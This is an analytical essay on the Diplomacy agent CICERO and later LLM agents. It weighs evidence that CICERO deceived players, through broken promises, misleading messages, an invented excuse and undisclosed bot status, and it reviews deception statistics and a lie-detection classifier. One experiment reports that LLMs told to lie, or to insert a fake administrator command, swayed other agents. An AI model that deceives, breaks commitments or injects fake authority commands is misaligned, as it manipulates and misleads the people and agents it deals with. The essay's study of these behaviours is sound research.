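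CICERO's messages may not be the only reason for this. People knew they were playing with a program and got better at spotting it as the game went on, so they may have rejected suggestions they would have accepted from a person. In a survey after the games, players agreed in 29% of responses that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, and disagreed in 52%. For other players in general, the figures were 33% and 31%. In the 2022 league, CICERO's opponents did not know which player it was. The 2024 result therefore shows how persuasive CICERO is when people are wary, and the rate in the league may have been higher.

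People persuaded CICERO less than half as often as they persuaded each other. This could mean either that it missed good offers or that its planner correctly rejected bad ones, as with England's request about Kiel and Holland.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO relies on strategy and has not mastered communication. *Democratizing Diplomacy* takes their study as a sign that specialized communication training may matter less than previously thought. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Strong planning accounts for much of CICERO's success, and people were more persuasive than it was. But CICERO could talk freely in every game it played with people, so neither the league nor the 24 games show how it would have done without that ability.

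Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a partial test in which CICERO would play people using only messages about game actions. They planned five to ten games. Even with ten, a win rate near 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the test could detect only a very large effect.

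## Whether CICERO was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues, who developed CICERO, claim that it won without much lying. They write that they controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy. Critics who read its game transcripts call it an expert liar. The two sides disagree partly about what CICERO did and partly about what honesty requires.

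### Four notions and one case

Suppose CICERO plays France, plans to support an English move into Belgium, and offers England that support. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. CICERO replans, finds that the attack has a higher expected score, and sends England no further messages before attacking at the end of the turn.

| Notion of honesty | What it asks of a player | CICERO in this case |
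|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Say only what fits your plan at the time | Passes, because it planned to give the support |
| Promise-keeping | Do what you said you would do | Fails |
| Openness | Tell the other player your plan, including any change | Fails |
| Non-deception | Don't use words or silence to make others believe something false | Depends on why it stayed silent |

If CICERO had no message to send after replanning, it did not try to mislead England. But CICERO also discards draft messages that would hurt its own plan. If the filter removed a warning that CICERO had drafted, the program kept England's false belief in place because the belief was useful.

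Few Diplomacy players would demand that others reveal their plans. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the game to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. Keeping promises matters more, because players rely on promises when they write their orders.

### What the design favors

CICERO's developers mainly aimed to make its messages sincere. They removed the turns most likely to involve lying from part of the training data, and based each message on the orders CICERO planned to submit at the time. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using the real plan "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", but may reveal the plan.

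They also mention a weakness. People rarely tell a player honestly that they are about to attack, so the hostile plans that give CICERO the most reason to mislead are also the least familiar inputs for its language model, which was trained on human messages.

The test of the filter that checks messages against the plan gives a rough idea of CICERO's sincerity. Of the roughly 760 messages that passed, seven (about 1%) contradicted the plan. CICERO sent around 130 messages per game, so that is about one contradiction per game. The true rate could be higher, because the test messages came from an early version of the agent and the developers used the same messages to set the filter's threshold. Still, "largely honest" is a fair description if honesty means sincerity about the current turn.

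CICERO's promises about later turns are hard to call sincere or insincere, because its planner chooses orders only for the current turn. When CICERO agrees to stay out of the English Channel next year, it has no plan for that year that the message could match or contradict.

Even a promise about the current turn binds CICERO only weakly. Its planner has no separate record of promises. They affect its choice through the anchor policy, which gives more probability to orders that fit the conversation. Suppose that after CICERO's offer to England, the anchor gives the supporting orders a probability of 80% and the attack 2%. With its lambda of 0.003, CICERO's preference for keeping its word is worth 0.003 × ln 40, or 1.1 percentage points of score, so it attacks if it expects to gain more than that. By comparison, if a player has six centers and its rivals have 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4, taking a center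 from one of the stronger rivals raises its share from 21.4% to 28.5% if the game ends there. The planner also can't calculate the trust it would lose by breaking a promise.

The filter for strategic blunders comes closer to an attempt to deceive, because it estimates how each draft would affect CICERO's score and drops those with the lowest estimates. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as influencing the partner's policy to benefit the agent, and say that in this calculation messages affect results only by changing beliefs. When CICERO plans an attack, a draft that makes the victim feel safe gets a high estimate. The other filter counters this by rejecting any draft that makes the planned attack look less likely by more than half a percentage point. Together, the two filters favor vague, friendly messages that neither reveal the attack nor deny it.

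### The transcripts

In *AI Deception*, posted in 2023 and published in *Patterns* in 2024, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues argue that CICERO was deceptive. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. To judge risk, they ask whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

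They also quote a 2022 statement by Mike Lewis, one of the developers, that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab". To test such claims, they use a standard with two parts: a commitment must be honest when a player makes it, and the player must then keep it. This combines sincerity with promise-keeping. They give four main examples:

- In one league game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
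- In the same game, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarized zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- Playing Austria, CICERO attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a technical failure had kept CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

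Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook-style survey, repeats this reading as fact.

The order of the messages doesn't settle the question. CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, so it could have dropped the attack while talking to England and returned to it afterward, though it would have had to change its plan twice. The language model could also have contradicted the plan without the filter catching it. Or the promise may have fallen outside the plan, because an intent is a list of orders and can't include a conditional promise like "if anyone invades, I will defend you". The orders CICERO was planning when it wrote to England would show which explanation is right. England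 was misled in any case, which is what matters under Park and colleagues' definition.

Of the other examples, the demilitarized zone and the non-aggression agreement are broken promises. CICERO's explanation to Russia may have been true, since the planner does predict attacks, but the language model wrote it without receiving any reasons from the planner. The girlfriend message was false. The model invented personal details because players in the training data talk about their own lives. The developers knew this and blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce it. Park and colleagues also count false statements that come from imitating text as deception, and suggest that the girlfriend message may have made the player trust CICERO more.

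Their broader conclusion, that CICERO learned to deceive despite Meta's efforts, is misleading about its training. The self-play had no messages, and the language model learned only to predict what people write, so nothing in training rewarded a successful lie. CICERO's misleading messages come from imitation, replanning and hand-designed filters. This doesn't excuse the messages, but it does change how to prevent them. For example, the developers could have made CICERO warn a partner whenever it abandoned a promise, though this would have lowered its score somewhat.

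Bakhtin and colleagues had already conceded in 2022 that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but they did not report how often it broke promises. Lewis's statement is harder to defend. CICERO may not have planned to betray England when it made its promise, but its planner later chose to attack, and most players would call that an intentional backstab.

### Counting lies and broken promises

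Park and colleagues give examples from selected games but don't give a rate or compare CICERO with human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues do both, using their 24 games between CICERO and people. They searched automatically for broken commitments, meaning orders that a player agreed to but didn't submit. The human players also marked each message they sent as a lie, the truth or neutral, and marked any message they received that they thought was a lie.

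| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments found | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | – | – |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than CICERO. Per message, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as CICERO broke commitments to them. But CICERO sent almost twice as many messages per player, so the search found nearly the same number of broken commitments over a whole game, 1.3 for each copy of CICERO and 1.4 for each person. The most useful comparison would be the share of its promises that each side broke, but the published figures don't include the number of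 promises made.

The search also makes many errors. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It can't recognize a promise that names no particular order. In one game, it missed that a person playing Italy had agreed to an alliance with CICERO's Turkey and then deceived it. It would probably also miss the demilitarized zone agreement in Park and colleagues' transcripts. The low rate for CICERO is therefore weak evidence that it kept the kind of promise they accuse it of breaking.

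The players' own labels cover a wider range of dishonesty, including hedging about alliances. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people lied to CICERO in 3.7% of messages and to other people in 0.6%, dividing both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives the 5.3% and 2.0% in the table. People still lied to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people did so because they believed CICERO does not hold grudges.

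People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but their suspicions are poor evidence of actual lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies. A random sample of 162 messages would have included about three. People may have suspected CICERO more because its messages contained contradictions and odd statements, or because they distrusted a program.

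### Judging other players' promises

CICERO has no lie detector during play. Bakhtin and colleagues used lie scores only to clean up training data, and instead rely on piKL, which gives a promise less weight when the player would gain more by breaking it. This protects CICERO's planning against lies but doesn't identify particular messages as suspicious.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used CICERO's value function to build such a warning system for human players. It looks at messages in which one player, the proposer, asks another, the target, to give certain orders. From these it calculates three quantities:

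- Bait is how much the target would gain by following the request instead of its own plan, if the proposer keeps its word.
- Switch is how much the target would lose if it follows the request and the proposer betrays it.
- Edge is how much more the proposer would gain from the betrayal if the target follows the request.

Suppose France asks England to send its fleet to Norway and promises to leave the Channel alone. England expects a score of 15% if it keeps its own plan. If it agrees, it expects 18% if France keeps its word and 9% if France attacks. France expects 22% from attacking if England agrees and 16% from attacking if England doesn't. The bait is 3 points (18 − 15), the switch 9 (18 − 9) and the edge 6 (22 − 16), so the offer is attractive to England but dangerous to accept.

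A classifier combines these three numbers with the text of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies:

| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with CICERO's values | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Same, with experts correcting the extracted proposals | 96.0% | 30.0% |
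| Earlier neural network trained on text and players' strength | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), asked directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |

The classifier flagged only 20 messages and was right about 19. Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages, though only 8% were lies, and was barely more accurate than chance. But the researchers had wanted to find as many lies as possible, and their classifier missed three out of four. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 had no proposal for it to evaluate, which is often true of lies about friendship or excuses for past moves.

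They also ran the system on a larger dataset from Meta, which they describe as containing messages from people and CICERO. Human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the messages it flagged. This figure measures promise-keeping, because reviewers compared the promises with the final orders, whereas the accuracy figure from the first test measures sincerity, because the senders had said whether they were lying. The paper gives one figure for the whole larger dataset, so it doesn't show how often CICERO's own offers were deceptive.

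A large edge shows that a player is tempted to lie, but honest players are often tempted too. The classifier flagged one truthful message, an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word.

### What the opponents knew

CICERO's opponents in the 2022 league did not know which games included a bot. The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included bots, but the researchers gave no notice in the games CICERO joined. Bakhtin and colleagues say they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players had said they tried to identify the bot so they could attack it.

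After the research ended, the researchers told all the participants about CICERO, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and gave them a way to get in touch. No message during the 40 games suggested that a player thought CICERO was a program, though one player said in chat after a game that they suspected it.

The researchers, rather than CICERO's planner, were responsible for this failure of openness. It also made CICERO's invented personal life more deceptive, since a player who knew about the program would hardly have believed it had a girlfriend. The researchers' scientific reason is sound, because attempts to find and attack the program, like those earlier players made, would have distorted the results. But the players agreed to have their conversations published only after they had been misled, and they had no chance to refuse to play.

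Both sides favor disclosure outside research. Park and colleagues recommend "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to make AI systems clearly distinguishable from people. Bakhtin and colleagues mention required disclosure in commercial and political uses as a possible safeguard against manipulation. They also call for more research on such safeguards before anyone deploys technology like CICERO in the real world.

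In a study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players knew that at least one opponent was a program and were asked to guess which. The researchers measured the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of programs that players identified with the share of their accusations that were correct. The score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. The researchers conclude that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know such agents exist. However, programs held about two thirds of the opposing seats. If the F-score treats programs as the group to be found, a player who guessed that every opponent was a program would also have scored about 0.8. The increase suggests that players learned something, but the final score is weak evidence that they could tell CICERO from a person.

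### Language models without a human-anchored planner

CICERO's design at least ties each message to a specific set of orders. The general-purpose language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* have no separate planner and no special training for the game. The same model negotiates, keeps private notes and chooses orders, so it can promise one thing while recording in its notes that it intends another, which CICERO's design tries to prevent.

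In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. At that rate, a model will sometimes break a sincere promise of support by writing the order incorrectly.

Another experiment tested persuasion in a position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships using a particular method, and ran 20 trials per method for each model. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Inserting a fake administrator's command into the message changed the other powers' attitudes about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, but shifted them more than twice as far. Mistral-Small played all the powers that Turkey had to persuade,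 so the results may only show how gullible that model is. The models lied because the researchers told them to, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they lie on their own.

One result suggests that promises may restrain some language models. OpenAI's o3 beat Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points in games with them (p = 0.79). Scores add up years survived, supply centers and a bonus for winning early. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. They did not test this explanation directly, and with 20 games per setting, the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

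*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* found that in human games, players who used any of eight tactics more, such as discussing moves, apologizing and reassuring, tended to gain more supply centers that year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, because longer messages contain more tactics and players who are doing well may have more to talk about.

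The researchers then trained three language models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which players gained centers. This brought the models' mix of tactics closer to that of people. But the tactics describe style, so an insincere apology counts the same as a sincere one. CICERO's developers tried to remove turns that involved lying from part of their training data, whereas these messages were selected for success. A lie that persuaded a neighbor to leave a center undefended could be among the examples the models learned to imitate.
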